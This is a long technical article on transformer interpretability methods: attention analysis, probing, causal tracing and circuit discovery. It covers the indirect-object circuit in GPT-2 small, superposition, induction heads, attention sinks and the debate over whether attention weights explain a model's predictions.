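# Attention analysis, probing, causal tracing and circuit discovery: how they explain transformer language models, and how far their conclusions hold

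## What happens inside a transformer, and what counts as explaining it

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Almost all current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. Engineers write the training procedure, but training sets the values of the model's parameters, which number in the billions in large models. Interpretability is the attempt to find out how a model reaches a given answer, which nobody can simply read off from those values.

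Much of this work uses four families of methods. Attention analysis inspects numbers that indicate which earlier words fed into each step of the computation. Probing trains a small classifier to predict some property of the text from the model's internal state. Causal tracing and related methods change the internal state and measure the effect on the output. Circuit discovery looks for the part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the boom in probing to 2016–2019. Studies of attention followed the arrival of the transformer, and the search for circuits spread from image models to language models in the early 2020s.

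The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences of this type. They picked this task, called "indirect object identification", because a simple rule solves it: give the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. The task also suits experiments because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because researchers can swap the names, places and objects within a fixed template (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, 2026).

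### From tokens to a prediction

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 words and word fragments. Most tokens include the space before the word, so the same word can be split differently when no space precedes it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the example of "Ralph", which is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. The Mary and John sentence is 14 tokens, one for each word and one for the comma.

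For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model, and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The stream then passes through a series of layers (12 in GPT-2 small), each with an attention part and an MLP part. Both parts read the stream and add something to it:

x ← x + Attention(x)

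x ← x + MLP(x)

The final vector at any position is therefore its starting value plus everything that the layers have added along the way. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. (A rescaling step, layer normalisation, precedes each read. The formulas here leave it out, as most of the literature does.)

An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. It computes W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The entries of σ(W₁x + b₁) are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as dimensions in the stream. Because an MLP never combines positions, information about Mary can reach the final "to" only through attention. But Wang and colleagues found that the task also depends on the MLPs. GPT-2 small could still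 do it when they disabled any single MLP layer after the first, but not when they disabled all of those layers together.

At the last position the model compares the final vector with one output vector per vocabulary token. Each comparison gives a logit, a raw score for that token as the next one. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum. For the Mary and John sentence the usual measure of success is the logit difference:

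logit(Mary) − logit(John) = (u_Mary − u_John) · x

where u_Mary and u_John are the two output vectors and x is the final residual stream vector. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The right name beat the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, yet its mean probability was only 49%, with most of the remainder going to words that are neither name.

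The logit difference is convenient because x is a sum, so, apart from the rescaling, the difference is a sum of separate contributions from each head and each MLP layer. But it doesn't change when a component raises both names' logits equally, perhaps because a person's name fits after "gave a drink to". The measure is therefore useful for studying how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not how it comes to favour a name at all.

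### Where a head looks and what it copies

Each attention layer of GPT-2 small contains 12 heads, which makes 144 in all. The heads in a layer work independently and their outputs simply add up. Take one head and one destination position t, say the final "to". The head multiplies the stream vector at t by a matrix W_Q to get a query. It multiplies the vector at every position s up to and including t by two further matrices to get a key and a value:

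q(t) = W_Q x(t),  k(s) = W_K x(s),  v(s) = W_V x(s)

The dot product of query and key gives a score for the pair of positions. The head divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the query (often 64 or 128), and a softmax, the same exponentiate-and-divide step as before, turns them into attention weights:

A(t, s) = softmax over s of [ q(t) · k(s) / √d ]

These lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 over s. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the stream at t:

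output(t) = W_O Σₛ A(t, s) v(s)

Elhage and colleagues rearranged these formulas in a way that much later work relies on. Substituting the definitions gives a score of x(t)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x(s) / √d and an output equal to the weighted sum of W_O W_V x(s). So the four matrices matter only in two pairs. The query-key pair determines which positions the head attends to, and the value-output pair determines what it copies from them and how that affects the prediction.

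The separation limits the model, most clearly in networks with a single attention layer. A head that attends from "in" or "at" to an earlier "keep" can raise the logits of "mind" and "bay", which helps with both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But the value-output pair acts only on the vector for "keep", so the same head also has to promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this kind.

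Wang and colleagues found three heads that attend strongly from the final "to" to "Mary" and raise the logit for "Mary", and two others that attend in the same way but lower it. A researcher who looked only at the attention weights could not tell which heads raised the logit and which lowered it.

Heads can also use the output of earlier heads. The query at the final "to" depends on everything earlier layers have written there, so if an earlier head has written that John occurs twice, a later head's query can direct attention away from John. Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 heads that works roughly like this.

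Some newer models change the attention heads or MLPs but keep the additive residual stream. In grouped-query attention, which Meta's Llama 3 uses, several heads share their keys and values. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 have many MLPs in a layer and run only a few of them for each token.

### Features, superposition and parts with several jobs

To interpret the numbers in a stream vector, most researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and they call such a direction a "feature". The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". On this view, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, and projecting it onto one of them shows how strongly that feature is present. Barez and colleagues regard this as an approximation that holds in some settings, and cite cases where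 no single direction captures what the model represents.

There is no reason to expect each dimension of the residual stream to represent a single feature, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model with identical behaviour. MLP neurons are better candidates for representing single features, because σ acts on each one separately, but many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

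Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offer an explanation. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore hold many more features than it has dimensions, if it can tolerate some interference, meaning that one active feature makes others look slightly active. This is superposition. To demonstrate it they trained a tiny network to squeeze five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them:

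- With features that were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three.
- With each feature absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Sparsity is what makes the arrangement pay, since features that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

At the time, it was unclear how far this applied to real language models. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, have since examined four open model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), treating each vocabulary token as a feature. In these models, over 50,000 tokens share at most a few thousand dimensions. The mean squared overlap between token directions fell roughly in proportion to one over the number of dimensions, as strong superposition predicts. This is solid evidence about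 the output vectors for tokens, but less direct evidence about abstract concepts in the middle of the network. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Researchers also disagree about whether overlap is only a drawback. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that related concepts overlap because they are related, and that the overlap itself carries meaning.

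Attention heads are no easier to interpret. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to break activations down into features. For each head, they inspected the ten features to which it contributed most. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of heads do at least two different jobs. That count rests on human judgement of a small sample, but they also tested one head by ablation. Head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2, counting from zero) copies digits from earlier in a text and completes web addresses, and ablating it hurt each task more than ablating any other head in its layer. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) also reports the reverse, that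 about a quarter of the attention units its method learned extend over several heads.

An attention head may therefore have no single function. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that if a head has several functions, disabling it shows that the head matters but not which function it was serving. Using a narrow set of prompts, like the Mary and John sentences, eases the problem because the head may perform only one of its functions on them. However, the finding may not describe the head's behavior on any other text.

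### Four questions about a component

The methods answer different questions, and the table orders them roughly by how much a positive answer would establish.

| Question | Method | On the Mary and John sentence | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the component look at? | Reading attention weights | See how much weight a head at the final "to" gives to "Mary" | Information could flow from "Mary" through this head |
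| What can one read from its activations? | Probing | Train a classifier to predict the repeated name from the stream at "to" | The activations contain that information |
| What changes when one alters it? | Ablation and activation patching | Swap in the head's output from a sentence with other names, then measure the logit difference again | The component affects the output on the prompts tested |
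| What algorithm do the parts carry out together? | Circuit discovery | Look for heads that detect the repeated name, rule it out and copy the other | A candidate account of the computation, which needs tests of its own |

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give a principled basis for an ordering like this, using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable there, but some earlier concept might cause both the activations and the refusal.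 If altering the layer changes how often the model refuses, the layer has an effect under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result holds for new kinds of attack.

Attention weights are not among their examples, but they also come from observing an undisturbed run, so they belong on the bottom rung with probes. Moving from observation to intervention is the large step. Moving from intervention to an algorithm is less secure than it looks. According to Joshi and colleagues, ablating a circuit shows an effect on the prompts tested, but does not show that the circuit is the only place where the behaviour is located. Observational methods are still useful because they often supply the targets for interventions. If a probe finds a direction, and altering the activations along it changes the output, that change is causal evidence.

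Causal tracing and circuit tracing are different methods. Causal tracing intervenes on the model itself. Researchers add noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Eiffel Tower", and then restore the clean activations one at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term more broadly, as a synonym for activation patching. Circuit tracing, the method of the paper *Circuit Tracing*, builds a replacement model in which more interpretable components stand in for the MLP layers. It then draws an attribution graph of the steps that lead to the output on one prompt.

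### Faithful and plausible explanations

Any of these methods can produce an explanation that sounds right but is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give the judge, because legal consequences depend on it.

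A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks*, a popular account of Anthropic's research, reports that when asked how it added two numbers, Claude describes the carrying method taught in school, although internally it computes the sum along parallel approximate paths.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would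 have nothing to do with how the model worked.

The same caution applies to the Mary and John sentence. One account of how GPT-2 small finds the answer is that it lists the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and gives the one that is left. This account is appealing largely because a person might do it that way, but its appeal is not evidence that the model does.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because explanations simplify and a critic can generally find inputs on which an explanation misdescribes the model. The degree may differ between models, tasks and even individual inputs, so they suggest asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its intended use. Research on circuits also uses "faithfulness" in a narrower, numerical sense, to mean how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the full model's output.

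## Reading attention patterns, and what the weights leave out

Attention weights are the easiest part of a transformer to inspect because the model computes them anyway. For a text of n tokens, each head produces an n × n matrix of weights, with a row for every destination token and a column for every source token. Researchers usually run many texts through the model, extract this matrix for each head, look for regularities, and name the head after what it seems to do. For example, a head that nearly always attends one position back is called a "previous-token head".

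### Naming heads in BERT

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) applied this procedure to BERT in *What Does BERT Look At?* BERT is a Google model that fills in hidden words instead of continuing a text, so its heads can attend forwards as well as backwards. The researchers extracted the weights of all 144 heads on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Some patterns were purely positional, as four heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token on average, and five gave more than half to the next one.

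To look for grammar, they treated each head as a classifier that needs no training. For a given word, they took the other word that the head attended to most as its prediction, then checked these predictions against newspaper sentences with grammatical annotations. One head in layer 8 matched direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed rule, which was to choose the word two places to the left. Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for a fixed rule. A head in layer 5 connected mentions of the same person or thing with 65% accuracy, close to the 69% achieved by a set of hand-written rules.

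The fixed rules are an important check because a head can score well while barely beating one. The best head for noun compounds scored 70.4%, but always choosing the next word scored 70.2%. No single head was good at grammar in general. The best one identified 34.5% of all relations, compared with 26.3% for the next-word rule. A small classifier that combined the attention weights of all the heads with information about the words reached 77%, so the grammatical information seems to be spread over many heads.

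These results show that some heads' weights correspond to grammatical structure, but not that BERT's predictions depend on this correspondence. A dispute began the same year over whether attention weights explain predictions at all.

### Induction heads

The induction head is a case where the evidence goes well beyond the pattern. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then occurs again (A B ... A). An induction head makes B more likely as the next token. After "Mrs Dursley", for instance, it raises the probability of "Dursley" when "Mrs" next comes up. It relies on a partner in an earlier layer:

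1. At B, a previous-token head attends one position back and adds a record of A to B's residual stream.
2. At the second A, the induction head's query matches the key at B, because that key now reflects the record of A. So the head attends to B.
3. The induction head's value-output pair copies B, which raises B's logit.

The previous-token head's attention weights show only that it attends to the preceding token, not that the later head depends on its output.

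*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, and its output must raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the head can't be relying on which words usually go together. Testing the second behaviour requires more than attention weights.

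Olsson and colleagues then asked how much these heads matter for in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict tokens late in a text better than early ones. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. (An advantage of 0.4 nats means the right token is about 1.5 times as probable.) Induction heads formed in the same window. But they point out that both changes could happen because models learn at that point to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads are only one result.

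So they changed the architecture. A one-layer model can't normally form an induction head, because no earlier head is available to record at B what came before it. They gave it a shortcut by blending each key with the key one position back:

k′(s) = λ k(s) + (1 − λ) k(s − 1)

where training sets λ, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. One-layer models then acquired the in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Ablations gave the most direct evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues regard their ablations of small models with MLPs as only suggestive on whether induction heads are the main mechanism, and they had no ablations of their largest models.

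Later work has partly filled that gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablating all the induction heads at once while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then performed at chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good causal evidence for one kind of task, though not for in-context learning as a whole.

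A different mechanism can also produce the same attention pattern. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of an earlier head that attends from the second A to the first A and copies its *position*. The induction head then attends to that position plus one. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) describes another variant in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks throughout a text. Some induction heads in these models match on the token that comes *after* the blank.

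### Large weights on short vectors

Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 went to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. If heads attended evenly to every token, the separator would receive about one sixty-fourth. The researchers suspected that attending to the separator was a way of doing nothing. In the direct-object head, for example, words that weren't nouns mostly attended to the separator. Gradients also showed that small changes to the attention on the separator barely affected BERT's predictions.

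It may seem strange that a head can give a token most of its attention and get almost nothing from it. But a head's output is a sum of terms A(t, s) W_O v(s), and the size of each term depends on the length of the vector as well as on the weight. Here is a head that attends to three tokens:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector (after W_O) | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
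| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The token with 70% of the attention contributes least. The one with 20% contributes nearly six times as much.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed norm-based analysis, which measures the length (norm) of each token's transformed vector after it is multiplied by the attention weight, instead of the weight alone. When they reanalysed BERT this way, the separator's contribution was small. The more attention the separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be before weighting (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words there was almost no relationship (−0.06), so raw weights mislead most about special tokens and, to a lesser extent, punctuation.

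They also found that common words have shorter vectors than rare ones, although the attention weights hardly depend on how common a word is. Words like "the" therefore have less influence in BERT than an attention map suggests. In a German-to-English translation model, norms were also more accurate than weights at showing which German word each English word came from.

A vector's length still doesn't measure its effect on the prediction. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long vector can be irrelevant to the prediction being studied. Norms alone also can't distinguish the GPT-2 small heads that raise the logit for "Mary" from those that lower it.

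### Mixed information in deeper layers

An attention weight in layer 8 refers to a position, but the vector at that position contains both information about the token there and whatever the first seven layers have moved in from other positions. High attention to "gave" in a late layer might therefore retrieve information about "John".

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, offer two methods for tracing attention back to the input tokens. Attention rollout multiplies the weights through the layers:

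M_l = 0.5 A_l + 0.5 I

R_l = M_l R_{l−1}, with R_0 = I

Here A_l is the matrix of attention weights in layer l, averaged over heads. The identity matrix I stands for the residual stream, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged. The entry R_l(t, s) estimates how much of the vector at position t, after layer l, comes from input token s.

Suppose "gave" attends to "John" with weight 0.8 in layer 1, and "to" attends to "gave" with weight 0.6 in layer 2. Halving these weights gives 0.4 and 0.3, so the path from "John" through "gave" to "to" has weight 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, even if "to" never attends to "John" directly. Rollout adds up the weights of all such paths. Attention flow instead treats the halved weights as pipe capacities. This path could carry 0.3, the capacity of its narrower pipe. An algorithm finds the largest total flow over all paths, taking into account that paths may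 share pipes.

To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, such as the one after "the key to the cabinets". They measured each token's importance by blanking out the token and recording how much the probability of the right answer changed. The table gives the rank correlation between this measure and each kind of attention.

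| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Raw weights were a fair guide in the first layer but close to useless in the middle ones, as one would expect if information mixes with depth. But the improvement doesn't carry over to every model and task. In the last layer of the verb model, the methods' correlations with a gradient-based measure of importance ranged from 0.46 to 0.61. On a sentiment task with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, none exceeded 0.14.

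I would expect failures of this kind, given how much the methods leave out.

Both methods leave out the value vectors and the MLPs, and both assume that the residual stream always contributes exactly half of each layer's output. In models such as GPT-2, where no token can attend to a later one, they also favour early tokens unless corrected. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout, but specifies that "information flow" refers to the rollout calculation, not to how the model's activations actually evolve.

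### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an early example of an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. In current language models, the sink is usually the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 210 studies, reports that the first token often receives more attention than any other token in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models.

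Softmax makes this likely because it forces a head's weights to sum to 1. A head that links objects to verbs still has to distribute its full attention when the current word isn't an object. If one token has a key that matches almost any query and a value vector close to zero, the head can attend to that token and leave the residual stream nearly unchanged.

That explains why a sink would be useful, but not how one forms. Several studies connect sinks to a sudden growth in the first token's vector. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that both the growth and the sinks appear at around layer 2 in Llama-2-7B. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the growth to a single layer, where normalisation and the MLP together enlarge some of the first token's activations several hundred times, and sinks appear in the next layer. *Before Attention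 Sinks Form* (2026) reports a possible earlier sign, a change in the geometry of the activations two or three layers beforehand. Editing that geometry alters later sinks but doesn't fully determine them.

In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) examine why the first token becomes a sink. They point out that it has nothing earlier to attend to, so it attends only to itself and its value vector never mixes with any other. When they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in five models, the share of heads that treated it as a sink (giving it an average weight above 0.3) rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. All five models encode position by rotating queries and keys, but giving the first token's key the rotation of another position made little difference in most of them.

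In GPT-2, which uses added position vectors instead, the first position's vector turns out to be crucial. GPT-2 also adds a learned constant b to every query. This adds b · k(s) to the score of position s, whatever the destination. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, show that the first MLP layer turns the first position's vector into one with a few enormous entries, and that later layers' key matrices turn those entries into keys closely aligned with b. On 300 texts, they measured the average weight that tokens in the second half of a text gave to the first position:

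- With no intervention, it was 0.563.
- When they zeroed the first token's own embedding, it was 0.561, so the identity of the token hardly matters.
- When they replaced the first position's vector with the second's, it fell to 0.017.
- When they removed b from every query, it fell to 0.251.

But other models have sinks without query constants, without MLPs, or without any position encoding. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism produces sinks in all architectures, and suggest that training forms them using whatever components are available. Sinks can also form at tokens other than the first. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) identifies these weaker sinks in 11 model families. They form when MLPs in the middle layers push other tokens' vectors towards the direction of the main sink.

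A column that is bright from top to bottom in an attention map is a reason for suspicion, but it may still matter. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), a study of image models, notes that such a column can mean either that heads are discarding attention or that one token is broadcasting shared information to all the others. Distinguishing between the two requires examining the value vectors.

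### Heads on ordinary text

A head's name usually reflects the texts on which researchers first studied it. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present a tool that Anthropic built for examining heads across a broad range of text, and use it on several heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had found that one of these heads helps to track the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text it also does two unrelated jobs:

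- The tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first.
- It attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret".

The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three jobs, so these are unlikely to be a single job. Luger and colleagues tried one year after another and found an unexpected limit: the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

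Another head was harder to interpret because its attention often ran between places and people with no obvious rule. When Luger and colleagues typed in their own sentences, they noticed that it seemed to pick out the item that didn't belong. They tested this with 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said that all were in a certain country, when one of them wasn't. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. On ordinary text the head's behaviour was much less consistent, and they think they have isolated only part of what it does.

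In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The word "a" itself doesn't explain this. Luger and colleagues calculated which features produced the attention score and found that features related to Zambia were active at "a". An earlier head had written them there when it attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", so that the country no longer stood out, the weight fell to 0.08.

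Someone with only the attention map might have dismissed the 0.87 as noise, or invented a reason why "a" mattered. The map supports the hypothesis that this head may be carrying information from the position of "a" to the position of "Ivory". It takes other methods to find out what that information is and whether the model's output depends on it.

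## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Before 2019, many papers highlighted the words with the largest attention weights and presented them, at least implicitly, as the reasons for a model's prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether this was justified. In one example, a model reads a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", gives "waste" a large weight, and puts the probability that the review is positive at 0.01. They found a very different set of weights, concentrated on the word "was", that produced the same probability. Highlighting the largest weights would therefore give two different explanations for the same prediction.

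### Jain and Wallace's two tests

The models in this study were not transformers. Most were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector h_t for each word. A single attention layer gives each word a weight α_t, and the classifier receives only the weighted average:

ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ α_t h_t)

where θ is a set of learned parameters and σ turns the score into a probability. Everything the classifier receives about the text passes through these weights, so this design ought to be a favourable case for attention as explanation.

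Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, two things should follow:

1. The weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters.
2. Different weights should produce a different prediction.

For the first test they used two other measures. One was the gradient, meaning how much the output responds to a tiny change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. The other was leave-one-out, the change in output when they deleted the word. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. (The ranges below cover the two classes in each dataset.)

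| Dataset | Gradients, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.37 means the two rankings agree on about 68% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The rankings agreed far more closely for the averaging model, which processes each word separately without a recurrent network.

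Noise from irrelevant words probably doesn't fully explain attention's low agreement with the other measures. Such words may make up most of a long text, and their arbitrary order would lower τ. But this noise should also lower the τ between gradients and leave-one-out, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace concede that attention might still agree with the other measures about the few most important words.

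For the second test they kept every h_t fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text. The prediction often barely changed, even when one word originally had most of the attention. For the film review the median change was 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference with a divergence that ranges from 0 (identical weights) to 0.69 (no overlap), and for many texts they found weights with a divergence near the maximum.

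Diabetes was an exception. When the model had classified a patient as diabetic, changing the attention weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the record identify the condition.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from altered weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all the others. Setting the weights by hand, separately for each text, shows what the last layer would do with weights that perhaps no trained model would produce. An average IMDB review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so we should expect some alternative weights to give the same result. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. Jain and Wallace had mentioned both possibilities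 as limitations of their study but emphasized them less.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests on the same kind of model. In the simplest, they retrained it with equal attention weights on every word. On IMDB, F1 (a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.902 to 0.879. On two news datasets, it fell by less than 0.01. They dropped both news datasets because they couldn't test whether attention explains predictions on tasks that hardly require it. One of them was 20 Newsgroups, which had produced some of Jain and Wallace's weakest correlations. Attention clearly helped on Diabetes, where F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

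Next they trained the ordinary model from eight random starting points, to see how much attention weights vary anyway. On short film-review sentences they varied little. For hospital records without diabetes they varied a lot, which makes the hand-set alternatives there look less remarkable. But this result could also count against attention: if retraining produces a different map and much the same predictions, it is harder to treat any one map as the reason for a prediction. (Two models could, of course, reach the same answer for different reasons.)

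The third test met their own objection to hand-set weights. They trained a complete second model, a, to match the predictions of the original, b, while moving its attention away:

loss = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

TVD measures the difference between the two models' predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how much the attention difference counts. On IMDB, one such adversary had an F1 of 0.905 and an average attention divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum. So a real model can compute very different weights and predict about equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge this, but add that changing the weights usually made the adversary match the original's predictions somewhat less closely, and that setting the weights by hand had made finding alternatives look much easier than it was.

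The last test checked whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. It used a small network that processes each word without its context and whose attention weights were fixed in advance. The table shows the network's F1 with weights from different sources.

| Source of the weights | IMDB | Diabetes | Short reviews | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.863 | 0.404 | 0.812 | 0.873 |
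| Learned by the small network | 0.888 | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.920 |
| Original LSTM | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.931 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.700 | 0.503 | 0.592 | 0.932 |

The original weights helped the small network more than weights it learned itself, and on three datasets the adversarial weights were much worse. Anemia, another task using hospital records, is the exception. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that the adversary's weights stayed closer to the original there because the data has many positive cases and few informative words. But the divergence was 0.58, compared with 0.61 or more on the other datasets, which seems a small gap to explain such a different result.

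This is good evidence that trained attention weights aren't arbitrary, because they pick out words that carry information about the answer. It is weaker evidence about what the LSTM itself relied on. The adversarial LSTM classified film reviews as well as the original did, using weights that hurt the small network's performance. It could presumably do so because each h_t also contains information about other words.

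### Context and the meaning of a weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) examined this mixing of words directly. Their test was less demanding than Jain and Wallace's. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the *vectors* entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how those vectors relate to the words at their positions. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classification changed.

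Removing the vector with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in most cases it did not change the decision. In a second test, vectors were removed in ranked order, highest first, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model whose vectors included context, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models whose vectors did not include context, attention generally did as well as gradients or better.

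Jain and Wallace's averaging model fits the same pattern. If the vectors for "waste", "of" and "time" all contain the information that the review is negative, it matters little which of them gets the attention. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) supports this account. It trained LSTMs to produce vectors that were less similar to one another, and shuffling the attention weights then changed the output significantly.

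*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the dispute, reports that the answer also depends on the task. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) had found that attention over a single text, as in sentiment classification, acts much like a gate on each word. They also found that altering the learned weights made performance significantly worse in translation, in tasks that compare two texts, and in self-attention networks, which include transformers.

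The review also casts doubt on a test that both sides had accepted, which was whether attention agrees with other importance measures. Neely and colleagues (2021) compared several established measures and found only slight agreement among them, so an explanation method could fail to match the others without being wrong. Agreement with gradients therefore isn't a general standard of faithfulness, but Jain and Wallace's result still needs an explanation because their two measures agreed with each other fairly well.

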